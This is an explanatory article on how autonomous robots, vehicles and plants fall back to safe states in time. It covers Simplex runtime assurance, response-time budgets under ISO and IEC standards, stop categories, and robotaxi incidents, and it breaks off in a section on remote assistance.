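# How autonomous robots, factories and security systems fall back to safety in time

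## What a fallback is and what it must guarantee

A fallback is what an autonomous system does instead of its task when it can no longer continue safely. For example, a robot brakes, a chemical plant closes its feed valves, or a computer network disconnects a machine that an intruder has taken over. A fallback must happen in time, because if a fault continues long enough, no action can prevent the harm. Control engineers, software engineers and carmakers have each studied this problem and coined their own terms for much the same parts.

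A warehouse robot is carrying a loaded shelf down an aisle at 2 metres per second, and a person is standing 3 metres ahead. Its main controller is a learned model, in this case a neural network trained on data to turn camera images into wheel speeds. The network crashes, but the wheels keep turning. If the brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 1 metre to stop, so braking must begin within the next 2 metres, which the robot covers in one second. The end of that second is the deadline, the last moment when starting the fallback can still prevent the harm. Detecting the fault, deciding what to do, switching to the fallback and engaging the brakes must all fit within that second.

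A separate component, the monitor, watches the robot and decides whether the fallback must start. If all goes well, the robot stops before it reaches the person. Standing still is then its safe state, a condition it can reach and hold without causing the harm in question. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state more broadly, as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. This definition allows some risk to remain, since a stopped robot can still trip somebody. The network is still faulty at this point, but braking has achieved containment, which means keeping the effects of a fault inside a set boundary whether or not anyone repairs it.

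### Five guarantees

The robot's fallback needs five separate properties, and it can have four of them and still hit the person.

The fallback must be available from the condition the system is in now. If the robot had been travelling at 3 metres per second with a 1-metre gap, it would have needed 2.25 metres to stop, and even perfect brakes would not have prevented a collision. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no control input can save. A vehicle with speed *v*, strongest braking *a* and a gap *d* to the obstacle can stop in time only if *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) separates admissible states, which break no safety limit at the moment, from recoverable ones, from which a backup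 controller can keep the system within limits from then on. The recoverable set contains all conditions from which the backup can still reach a safe state without harm on the way. The system has to stay within this set during normal operation, so a robot that wants a working fallback near people has to slow down near them even when nothing is wrong.

A fallback must also finish in time. Suppose the robot is well inside its recoverable set when the network fails, but the braking program has to wait because a runaway calculation is using the processor. Half a second after the deadline, the robot reaches the person at full speed. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) treats such overruns as faults in their own right and offers two protections. The system can count the processor cycles each program uses and compare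 them with the expected number, or it can give the safety program a higher priority than every program it guards against.

A fallback can also cause harm before it reaches a safe state. Hard braking could tip the shelf's load onto the person the braking was meant to protect, and a swerve could hit somebody else. The engineers behind Auto GCAS, a system that takes the controls of an F-16 fighter when it is about to fly into the ground, ranked their requirements with such harm in mind. Hobbs and colleagues report that "do no harm" came first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" only third. For instance, the system must not start its recovery manoeuvre during aerial refuelling or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. This ranking proved critical to the system's acceptance.

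A fallback must end in a state that the system can hold for as long as necessary. A robot stopped on a ramp will roll when its battery dies if its brakes need power to hold. A robot also fails to hold its safe state if it starts moving again by itself with the fault still present. Some of the work that Stolte and colleagues review therefore requires a system to stay in its safe state until some further measure is taken, such as an external reset. The right end state depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues list rest for ground vehicles, loiter circles for fixed-wing aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft. Such end states also make a proof of safety possible, because a simulation only has to cover the few seconds until the system reaches a state where it can stay. Road vehicle standards use the term minimal risk condition for the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle must reach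 when it cannot finish its trip. Stolte and colleagues point out that this condition is not necessarily safe under one technical report's definition. For example, a car stopped in a fast lane could be hit by other traffic.

Last, the fallback must work despite the failure that makes it necessary. This is easy to get wrong. If the braking program runs on the same computer as the neural network, one crash can disable both. If the monitor measures distance with a camera that has gone blind, it cannot tell when to trigger the fallback. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) finds this gap in the original version of Simplex, the best-known design that pairs a main controller with a backup. That version protects only against faults in the main controller, so a fault that crashes the operating system can also disable the backup. One remedy is to put the backup on a separate programmable chip that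 does not depend on the operating system. Physical damage is harder to deal with. A worn brake lengthens the stopping distance, so the recoverable set that the engineers calculated for a good brake is too large.

These guarantees can conflict. A failed navigation unit could lead Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks that its supporting subsystems are working and stays off if one has failed. That rule prevents a harmful recovery but leaves the pilot with no automatic recovery until the subsystem works again.

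### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance is a design in which a monitor and a backup controller keep an untrusted main controller within safe limits during operation. An alarm alone does not qualify. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that runtime assurance requires a backup and a condition for switching to it.

Simplex began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. In their 1995 report, Sha and colleagues, then at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, describe a similar need at a plant where researchers had found a minor software change that would raise product yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to modify the code had stopped the whole process and cost thousands of dollars. Simplex lets the new software run but keeps a trusted fallback beside it that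 can take over. To demonstrate this, they used software to balance an inverted pendulum and invited audiences to insert any bugs they liked into the control program while it ran. According to the report, changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

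In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They set a timer and let the fast program reorder the list, but not add, delete or alter items. If it finishes in time, the system quickly checks whether the list is in order. If the fast program misses the deadline or the list fails the check, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is always correctly sorted, no matter what replaces the fast program, even a person sorting by hand.

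The same approach does not quite work for a moving machine, because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha argues that it is enough to know what state the command would leave the machine in. If the backup could still recover from that state, the command may go through, whether or not it is correct. Simplex therefore combines an untrusted main controller, a trusted backup controller and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The decision module can also return control to the main controller, as it does in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) once the system is safe and stable again.

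This is also why an engineer can use a learned controller that nobody has verified. Suppose the warehouse robot starts inside its recoverable set. At each control step, the decision module lets the neural network's command through only if the robot would still be inside the set one step later. Otherwise the backup takes over, and it can keep the robot inside the set because that is how the set is defined. Either way, the next step starts inside the set, and so does every step after it. This argument doesn't depend on how the network chose its command. As Hobbs and colleagues note, the safety proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they retrain or replace that controller. The backup can also be far less capable than the network, since it has to brake the robot but doesn't have to find shelves. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical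 Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex.

Simulations give some support for this. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* reports tests on microgrids (small local power networks) with neural networks as the main controllers. The microgrids stayed safe even under deliberate attacks on the neural controller. On average, the switch to the fallback came only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred, so the safety margin took away little of the neural controller's working time.

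Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) try to state the exact conditions for this argument in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft preprint. The main controller must be able to reach the motors only through the check. The fallback needs its own certificate. The check must also get the whole set of permitted actions right, which is a stricter demand than judging each proposed action well. Suppose a check wrongly admits a given unsafe action 5% of the time, and the controller may try again after each refusal. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe proposals gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty proposals, it is 92%. This can happen without anyone intending it, because many planners built on learned models propose several candidates and retry.

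Even with a sound check on the whole set, the risks of individual decisions add up. In their preprint, Wan and colleagues bound the total chance of a violation by the sum of the per-step error probabilities plus the risk remaining in the fallback's certificate. A robot that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions in an hour. To keep the summed part of the bound below one in a thousand per hour, with the risk divided equally among decisions, each decision's error probability must be less than three in a hundred million. Repeated statistical tests are unlikely to achieve that, and Wan and colleagues advise making the check itself a fixed calculation, so that all the statistical risk comes from estimating where the robot and the person are.

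The guarantee is most vulnerable to errors in that estimate and in the physical model behind the recoverable set. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes that the guarantee doesn't cover abrupt changes beyond the assumed disturbances. An oil spill on the warehouse floor would be such a change, unless the engineers had allowed for it. The architecture also doesn't make a bad controller useful. If a network keeps proposing dangerous commands, the robot will stand in the aisle most of the day. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance is no substitute for having some confidence in the main controller. They advise against adding it where a simple controller that engineers can verify in full would do the job.

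### Stopping and carrying on

The warehouse robot can fall back by stopping, but the fallback for an aircraft in flight has to keep it flying. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example of Simplex thinking in practice. It has a sophisticated normal controller and a second one based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second one can handle, so that the second one can take over.

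Engineers call the first kind of design fail-safe and the second fail-operational, though usage is loose. Stolte and colleagues found that publications on automated driving often use these words without defining them, and that some authors count reduced operation as fail-operational while others do not. Their own scheme asks whether the system is still in a safe state after the fault, whether it still does its job, and how well:

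| Term | After the fault, the system |
|---|---|
| Fail-operational | stays safe and does its job at full performance |
| Fail-degraded | stays safe and does its job at reduced performance |
| Fail-safe | gives up its job and moves to a defined condition in which it stays safe |
| Fail-unsafe | cannot stay safe |

A car is fail-degraded if its engine drops into limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip slowly. The label applies to a particular combination of faults, not to the machine as a whole, and it can differ between a component and the system that contains it. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steering system with two electric motors and no mechanical link to the wheel. If one motor fails and goes limp, that motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if it can supply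 only enough to steer safely.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which deal with an emergency and return control as soon as possible, from reversionary controllers, which take over the rest of the task. Designers have much more to verify in a reversionary controller because it must handle anything that could happen during the rest of the flight, while a recovery controller can be a single manoeuvre. This also makes the fourth guarantee, that the end state lasts, the hardest to give for a reversionary controller.

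### In advance or on the spot

Designers of any such system have to choose when to work out the fallback. If they do it in advance, they can prove and test it without time pressure, but it covers only the cases they foresaw. A fallback planned on the spot can fit an unforeseen case, but it is harder to check, and planning it uses up time before the deadline. Auto GCAS on the F-16 is close to the first approach, since every recovery is the same roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up. The rule for switching to the fallback involves a similar trade-off. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that conditions computed beforehand take very little computation to evaluate in operation but can be overcautious, whereas "proofs on demand" carry out the certification during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture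 for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes an intermediate approach, in which checks during operation replace an advance proof that the backup is safe, so even the backup can be a neural network. In one of the paper's case studies, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16s although the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. The checks have to run while the aircraft are already closing on each other, so the remaining time limits what such a design can do.

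## How the deadline is set and the time divided

The warehouse robot had one second in which to start braking. To find such a figure for any system, engineers first estimate how long a fault would take to cause harm if nothing intervened. Everything the fallback does must fit within that time:

detection + decision + switching + physical response + margin ≤ time from fault to unavoidable harm

The right-hand side is the time budget. Brakes and valves take time to act, so the deadline for starting the fallback comes before the harm.

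Detection lasts from when the fault begins until the monitor registers it. A sensor's supplier can state how often the device takes a reading, but part of the delay depends on the installation. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis, gives the example of a thermocouple in a chemical reactor, where the metal sleeve around it has to heat up before it can register the rise. Detection also takes longer if the monitor waits for confirmation to rule out false alarms. A monitor that takes ten readings a second and acts only on the third bad one in a row adds 0.2 seconds.

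The monitor then needs time to decide whether to start the fallback, and programmers have to measure this time on the processor that will run the monitor. Decision time grows as the calculation becomes more complex and as more programs share the processor. Switching time covers the handover to the fallback, including any message that must cross a network to reach the brakes or valves. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) notes that delays in cars increase when designers spread a function over many components. Centralising the computing reduces the delay but creates a single point of failure.

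Physical response is the time from the command to the safe state, and engineers can measure it by stopping the machine. It is often the largest share of the total response time. By Marszal's rule of thumb, a valve moves about one inch per second, so a six-inch valve takes about six seconds to close, while the sensor and the logic typically need 0.1 to 0.3 seconds each. His default for plants is ten seconds in total, with one for the sensor, one for the logic and eight for the valve. A 30-inch valve may need 30 seconds, which brings the total to 32. Engineers then have to confirm that the process allows that much time. Marszal sharply criticizes specifications that give only the total, because the valve's supplier needs to know how fast the valve must move.

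The margin covers errors in the other estimates. A common rule in the process industries is that the whole response should take less than half the time available. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden (2022) argues that this figure could be justified because equipment slows down with age, as deposits make valves stick and sensors respond more slowly. He suggests assuming that response time grows by 0.5% a year for logic, 2% for sensors and valves on clean duty, and 7%, compounding, for parts prone to fouling.

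With those figures, Marszal's ten-second function would take about 18.4 seconds after ten years if its valve is prone to fouling and its sensor is not. A process that allows 15 seconds would be safe when the plant opens but unsafe before the equipment is due for renewal. Dearden offers the percentages only because he has nothing better, and he wants plants to replace them with their own test results. But his calculation shows that the 50% rule fits some equipment badly. The rule allows response time to grow by 7% a year for ten years, which is far more than an electrical switch should need. Over twenty years, the same growth would quadruple the response time and exceed the margin.

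### The same limit in three sectors

Standards for road vehicles, process plants and machinery each set this limit in their own terms:

| | Road vehicles (ISO 26262) | Process plants (IEC 61511) | People near machines (ISO 13855) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the limit | Fault tolerant time interval | Process safety time | Separation distance |
| Starts when | a fault occurs | the process or its control system fails | a person triggers the sensor |
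| Ends when | a hazardous event could occur | the hazardous event occurs | the person could reach the danger |
| What must fit inside | fault detection and reaction | response of sensor, logic and valve | overall system response time |

Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* describes the first two as similar and calls it a pity that the standards do not use the same terms.

For cars, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 defines the limit as the minimum time span from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024). If a steering fault could cause a crash after 0.3 seconds on a narrow road and after 2 seconds on an empty one, the limit is 0.3 seconds. Engineers can record definitively when the fault occurred, but they have no fixed point for the start of the hazardous event and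 currently rely on subjective judgement. One team might decide that the event starts when a drifting car touches the lane marking, and another when it enters the next lane.

Carmakers also have to divide the interval among components, and *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) finds that the standard gives very little guidance on how. Time is especially tight when a car cannot reach a safe state simply by switching something off and a second driving system must take over. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) requires every step of that switch-over to finish within the interval.

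Process engineers have had more trouble with the start of the interval than with its end. Process safety time starts with the original failure, for instance when a reactor's cooling pump stops. Coolant keeps flowing for a while, and the reactor warms slowly through its normal range before it reaches the trip point, the temperature at which the safety system acts. Suppose the reactor would burst ten minutes after the pump failed, but the temperature reaches the trip point after nine and a half. The process safety time is ten minutes, yet the safety system has only 30 seconds to prevent the explosion. A valve that takes two minutes to close would appear to meet the standard's ten-minute limit, but it would close too late.

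Practitioners use "process safety time" for different periods. Dearden uses it for the shorter period, which starts at the trip point. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, uses it for the longer period, which it splits into the time to trip and the time left for the safety system. Marszal, who sits on the IEC 61511 committee, said in January 2025 that the standard's next edition would base the requirement on a new term, "maximum equipment response time", which covers only the shorter period. The set that IEC (2026) published in February still contained the 2016 text with its 2017 amendment. For now, anyone who reads a process safety time in a plant's documents has to check when the period starts.

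Machinery engineers turn the calculation around. A carmaker has to make the equipment fast enough for a limit set by the road. The builder of a robot cell can measure how long the robot takes to stop and then place the sensor far enough away, so that the distance provides the time. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of ISO 13855, defines the separation distance as the minimum distance between the protective device and the hazard zone that keeps a person from reaching the zone before the dangerous function has ceased. The formula, as set out in Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, is:

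*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*DS + *Z*

*K* is the speed of approach, which is 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand. *T* is the overall system response time, from the moment the sensor triggers until the machine reaches a safe condition. *D*DS is the distance that a hand or other body part can move past the sensor before triggering it. *Z* allows for other factors, such as measurement errors and brakes that lose torque.

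A fixed distance suits a robot that works at full speed until somebody comes near. Where people and robots share a space, the robot can instead track the person and change its speed or path so that they always stay far enough apart. ISO 13855 calls this speed and separation control. The detailed rules for industrial robots used to be in a separate document on collaborative robots, but IBF Solutions reports that they are now in ISO 10218-2, whose current edition is ISO's *Robotics* (2025).

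### A person walking towards a robot arm

A person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot arm. The arm's safety system needs 0.1 seconds to sense the person, 0.1 seconds to decide and switch, and 0.3 seconds to stop the arm. In those 0.5 seconds the person covers 0.8 metres, so the sensor must trigger when the person is at least that far from the danger, plus the allowances *D*DS and *Z*.

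Now suppose the system first queries a learned model and waits 2 seconds for the output. The person covers another 3.2 metres in that time, so the distance grows from 0.8 to 4 metres. In many factories that would take up the aisle or the neighbouring workstation. Making the arm stop twice as fast would shorten the distance by only 0.24 metres. If the arm starts to stop at once and the system queries the model afterwards, the delay adds no distance. This is a strong reason to keep slow reasoning out of the period before the deadline.

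The 0.8 metres also depends on who is approaching and how fast. ISO describes its approach speeds as proven in practical experience, but they exclude running, jumping and falling, and the standard covers only people aged 14 and over. Somebody running at 4 metres per second would cover 2 metres in the same half-second and reach the arm while it was still moving.

### Why the average does not help

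If a robot arm usually stops in 0.3 seconds but occasionally takes 0.6, the separation distance has to allow for 0.6, because a person may arrive on one of the slower occasions. Siemens therefore tells engineers in *Configuring the safety program* to always assume the maximum response time, which must be shorter than the process safety time. For safety systems that communicate over a network, the OPC Foundation goes further by defining *safety function response time* as the worst case in the presence of errors or failures.

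For software, the relevant figure is the worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take on particular hardware, whatever its inputs and the state of the processor. Repeated timing runs give only a lower bound, because they may not include the slowest combination of inputs and processor state. A program can take far longer than usual if the data it needs is not in the processor's fast memory, or if another program interrupts it.

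*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, which tests a Simplex design, shows how much a decision module's worst-case time can exceed its average. The team timed the module on a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its path. Over 81,749 decisions, the module took 0.0281 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0396 milliseconds. The slowest decision took 4.1303 milliseconds, about 147 times the average. An engineer who budgeted for the average plus three standard deviations would have allowed about 0.15 milliseconds, but the slowest decision took 28 times as long.

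The robot makes a decision every 50 milliseconds, and the slowest decision observed took 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of that period. The design therefore looks practical, but the sample amounts to only about 68 minutes of driving, and longer delays may occur outside it. The researchers call their timing analysis preliminary and say a formal one is needed because of the gap between the average and the worst case.

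Testing practice for mechanical equipment would be a poor guide here. Pilz explains that builders of new machinery may measure *T* ten times and use the highest value. This is reasonable for a brake, because its stopping time varies fairly little, but ten decisions picked at random from the robot's log would include the slowest one only about once in 8,000 attempts.

The decisions were fast partly because the team had done the hard calculations beforehand. Computing the recoverable set for one configuration of the backup controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop, and the robot then only had to look up whether its predicted position lay inside the set. According to the study, guaranteeing that such calculations finish in time on a small onboard computer is a major challenge for systems that do them during operation. If a calculation is still running at the end of the control period, the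 monitor has no valid answer and needs a rule for that case.

Networks create a similar problem, since a monitor that waits for a message may wait forever if the sender has failed. *Maxwait* (2026) describes a remedy for an automatic emergency braking system that combines radar with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. If the braking program starts only when data arrives, it may sit idle when a sensor stops sending. The remedy is to start the program with a timer instead and cap how long it may wait for its inputs. When the cap expires, the program can detect that an input is missing and run a fault handler. This works even if the whole network fails, as long as the local computer is running. Designers still have to choose the cap carefully, because a long one uses up the time budget and a short one makes the system treat late messages as lost.

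Fast computing alone did not keep the delivery robot safe. In theory, its decision module needed to look only one control period ahead, but with that setting the real robot strayed beyond its 1-metre limit in every configuration. Only a look-ahead of 15 periods (0.75 seconds), about 180 times as long as the slowest decision, kept it within the limit in all of them. The researchers attribute the difference between theory and practice to physical effects missing from their model, and propose adding wheel slip and motor delays to it.

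### Why the deadline moves

A designer cannot give a mobile robot a single deadline. If the robot travels at speed *v*, brakes at rate *a* and has a gap *d* in front of it, the time left to start braking is:

*t* = *d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*)

For the warehouse robot, with a 3-metre gap, a speed of 2 metres per second and braking of 2 metres per second squared, this gives the one second from before. Subtracting times would give a stricter limit of 0.5 seconds, because the robot would reach the person in 1.5 seconds without braking and needs 1 second to stop. The calculation in distances gives the exact limit because it accounts for the robot covering less ground as it brakes, which postpones the collision. Subtracting times errs on the safe side for a machine that slows steadily.

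Load changes *a*. If the shelf doubles the robot's total mass and the braking force stays the same, the time left falls from 1 second to 0.5. A wet floor can have the same effect. Surroundings change *d*. If a person steps out from behind a shelf 1.5 metres ahead, the lightly loaded robot has 0.25 seconds. A monitor with a fixed deadline must always assume the worst of these conditions. A monitor that recalculates the deadline can let the robot go faster in an empty hall, but the safety of the fallback then also depends on correct readings of speed, load and distance.

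Slowing down gives the robot more time to start braking, because it takes longer to cover the gap and needs less of it to stop. At 1 metre per second, the robot has 2.75 seconds to start braking with a 3-metre gap, and 1.25 seconds when the person steps out at 1.5 metres. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) applies the same idea to a partly faulty car, where the system can enforce a lower driving speed if errors become frequent enough to threaten timely braking. In a chemical plant, engineers can gain time by setting the trip point lower so that the safety system acts earlier, but this causes more unnecessary shutdowns.

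The calculation changes again if the person is walking towards the robot. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 added a formula for mobile machines that includes the distance the machine travels before it stops. The table applies this formula to the warehouse robot, assuming that sensing, deciding and switching take 0.2 seconds, that the robot does not speed up during that time, and that *D*DS and *Z* are zero.

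| Robot's speed | Time to brake | Person walks | Robot travels | Distance needed | With a 2-second query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1 s | 1.92 m | 1.40 m | 3.32 m | 10.52 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 s | 1.12 m | 0.45 m | 1.57 m | 6.77 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.25 s | 0.72 m | 0.16 m | 0.88 m | 5.08 m |

At full speed, the 3-metre gap that was enough for a person standing still is too short for one who is approaching. Halving the speed cuts the necessary distance by more than half. Slowing down helps much less when the system must wait for a learned model, because the person keeps walking during the wait. Even at 0.5 metres per second, querying the model makes the necessary distance nearly six times as long.

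## Stopping and other safe states for robots and vehicles

Most machines that move on the ground, like the warehouse robot, fall back to safety by stopping. They can stop in several ways, which differ in what must keep working during the stop and what holds the machine in place afterwards. For some machines, and in some places, stopping is dangerous.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories according to when the motors lose power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists them for users of the company's robot arms, in substance as follows:

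| Stop category | How the machine stops | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once, and brakes or friction do the rest | Off |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control | Off once it has stopped |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control | On |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest things working, because a motor without power cannot drive the arm even if the controller sends faulty commands. Many arms also have spring-loaded brakes that clamp shut when the power goes off. But nothing steers the arm while it slows down, and a machine without such brakes coasts. Schneider Electric, which makes motor drives, warns users to stay out of the working area until the machine has finished coasting.

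In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the robot's arm to a halt before the controller cuts their power. One of ABB's robot controllers cuts it after about one second, according to its manual, published online as ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*. This stop is the default when a sensor detects a person in the robot's area.

The sequence relies on the motors and their controller to brake the arm. If a fault disables them, the arm could keep moving at full speed until the power goes off a second later, and the brakes then need another 0.3 seconds. For the person walking towards the arm in the previous section, the total response time grows from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the separation distance from 0.8 to 2.4 metres. Schneider Electric warns that the controlled part of the stop is not safety-relevant in its drive, so a designer cannot count on it. Some safety systems therefore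 measure the deceleration and cut the power early if the arm is not slowing as it should.

A category 2 stop leaves the motors on, so the arm can hold its position precisely and resume work at once. But a faulty drive could then move the arm while somebody is standing next to it. *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, therefore rules out category 2 for shutdowns in the event of danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode.

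For an arm that is holding a heavy load, category 1 is usually the best choice, because an abrupt category 0 stop could swing the load or jerk it out of the gripper. With category 1, the motors bring the load gently to rest, and the brakes then hold it without power, so a later controller fault cannot move it. Category 2 suits a short pause when nothing is wrong with the arm. If the controller or drive is faulty, category 0 may be the only stop that works, and the designer has to accept that the load may swing and keep people out of its reach. A suction gripper drops its load when the pump stops, so either the pump needs its own power supply or the gripper must hold the load mechanically. According to Schneider Electric's summary of the rules, the choice of category follows from the risk assessment for the particular machine.

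### Robots that need power to stay up

All three categories assume that the machine will stay where it is once it has stopped, but a drone falls if its motors are off. From a height of 30 metres, it hits the ground after about 2.5 seconds, at 24 metres per second if air resistance is small. A drone can hover only until its battery runs out, so the safe state it can hold for as long as necessary is on the ground. Its recoverable set therefore contains only positions from which it can still reach a landing place. A drone that has five minutes of charge, flies at 10 metres per second and needs one minute to land must stay within 2.4 kilometres of a landing place, and closer if there is a headwind. If a motor fails, the drone may not be able to fly there, and a parachute helps only if the drone is high enough for it to open.

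A humanoid robot that balances on two legs can also fall when it loses power. If a robot modelled as a rigid uniform column 1.8 metres tall loses power while leaning by one degree, it reaches the floor in just under two seconds, and its head lands at about 7 metres per second. A real robot would fold at the joints and fall differently, but it would still endanger a person standing a metre away. The safe distance from a balancing robot therefore has to include the robot's height, even when the robot is standing still.

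Such a robot can keep its motors on and go on balancing, which resembles a category 2 stop. It can also kneel or sit down, then cut the power, which resembles a category 1 stop with a much longer controlled phase. Both need working motors, balance sensors and control software. If one of these has failed, the robot may be unable to reach a safe state, and the remaining protection is to keep people out of the area where it could fall.

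Industrial safety standards do not yet fully cover these machines. BSI, the British standards body, says in its proposal for a new standard that ISO 3691-4 on driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 on industrial robots does not deal with the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/WD 25785-1*, an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. By June 2026, ISO had moved it to the next stage, a committee draft for national bodies to comment on. It still has to pass a wider ballot before publication, so nobody can yet certify a humanoid against it.

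The draft applies to robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and leaves out household robots, drones and robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. A second part will cover integrating balancing robots into a workplace. A factory that wants to use a humanoid today has to work out the robot's safe states from its own risk assessment.

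### The minimal risk condition

Other vehicles can hit a stopped car, so a car's minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state it enters when it cannot finish a trip, depends on where it stops. The car can stop in its lane, move to the shoulder, or drive to the next exit or parking place. Each option generally leaves the car in a safer position than the one before, but takes longer and needs more of the car to be working. Stopping in the lane may need little more than brakes and enough steering to stay in it, while moving to the shoulder also requires the car to detect traffic behind and beside it.

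A car with a person at the wheel can first try to hand over control. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, calls this request a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. The car may skip this wait if it has a severe failure. During the manoeuvre it slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

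At 130 kilometres per hour, the highest speed the amended regulation allows, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. If the driver does not take over, for example because they have fallen asleep, the car brakes to a stop. At 4 metres per second squared, this takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The automated system must therefore be able to drive for about 19 seconds and half a kilometre after asking for help. Ten seconds is far too long to wait when a pedestrian steps into the road, so emergency braking has to work without the driver. The handover suits problems the car can foresee, such as the end of the stretch of road it can handle.

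Robotaxis have no driver, so the software decides whether to stop in place or move somewhere safer. Two incidents show how each option can go wrong.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told the US road safety regulator in its recall report that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and so had tried to move the car out of traffic. That could have been sensible after a side impact, but here a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk caused further injury, which the third guarantee in the first section rules out. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a collision. Regulators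 revoked its permit, and the company eventually shut down, according to the Cyprus Mail.

The obvious remedy is for the car to stay stopped after any collision unless it can rule out that somebody is underneath it or in its way. This causes little trouble on a quiet street, but on a fast road a stopped car is an obstacle to other traffic.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road across Wuhan. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) cites a police statement that more than 100 cars were affected. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* attributes "at least 100" to a traffic officer in a video. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of elevated ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were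 afraid to get out. Police reported no injuries. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, mentions several crashes in which drivers hit stopped robotaxis from behind.

Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and gave no details. The commentary on 凤凰网 blames a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which it says triggered a minimal risk strategy of stopping in place. Neither Baidu nor the authorities have confirmed this. If it is correct, the fallback worked as designed but stopped the cars in the wrong places. One passenger's account suggests a better manoeuvre was possible. According to *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a report by Hong Kong's HK01, his car stood on an elevated road for nearly two hours and then drove itself to the shoulder. The connection may have come back by then, so this does not prove that the car could have done the same at the start.

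The Wuhan stoppage also involved many robotaxis at once. Police can cordon off a single robotaxi stopped in the middle lane, but a hundred stopped by a common cause can block the roads that rescuers need. An operator therefore has to assess the minimal risk condition for the whole fleet as well as for each vehicle.

### When many cars need help at once

Robotaxi operators employ remote staff to help cars in situations their software cannot resolve. At Waymo, which Alphabet owns, staff respond to queries from the car's driving software. This works well as long as cars need help at different times.

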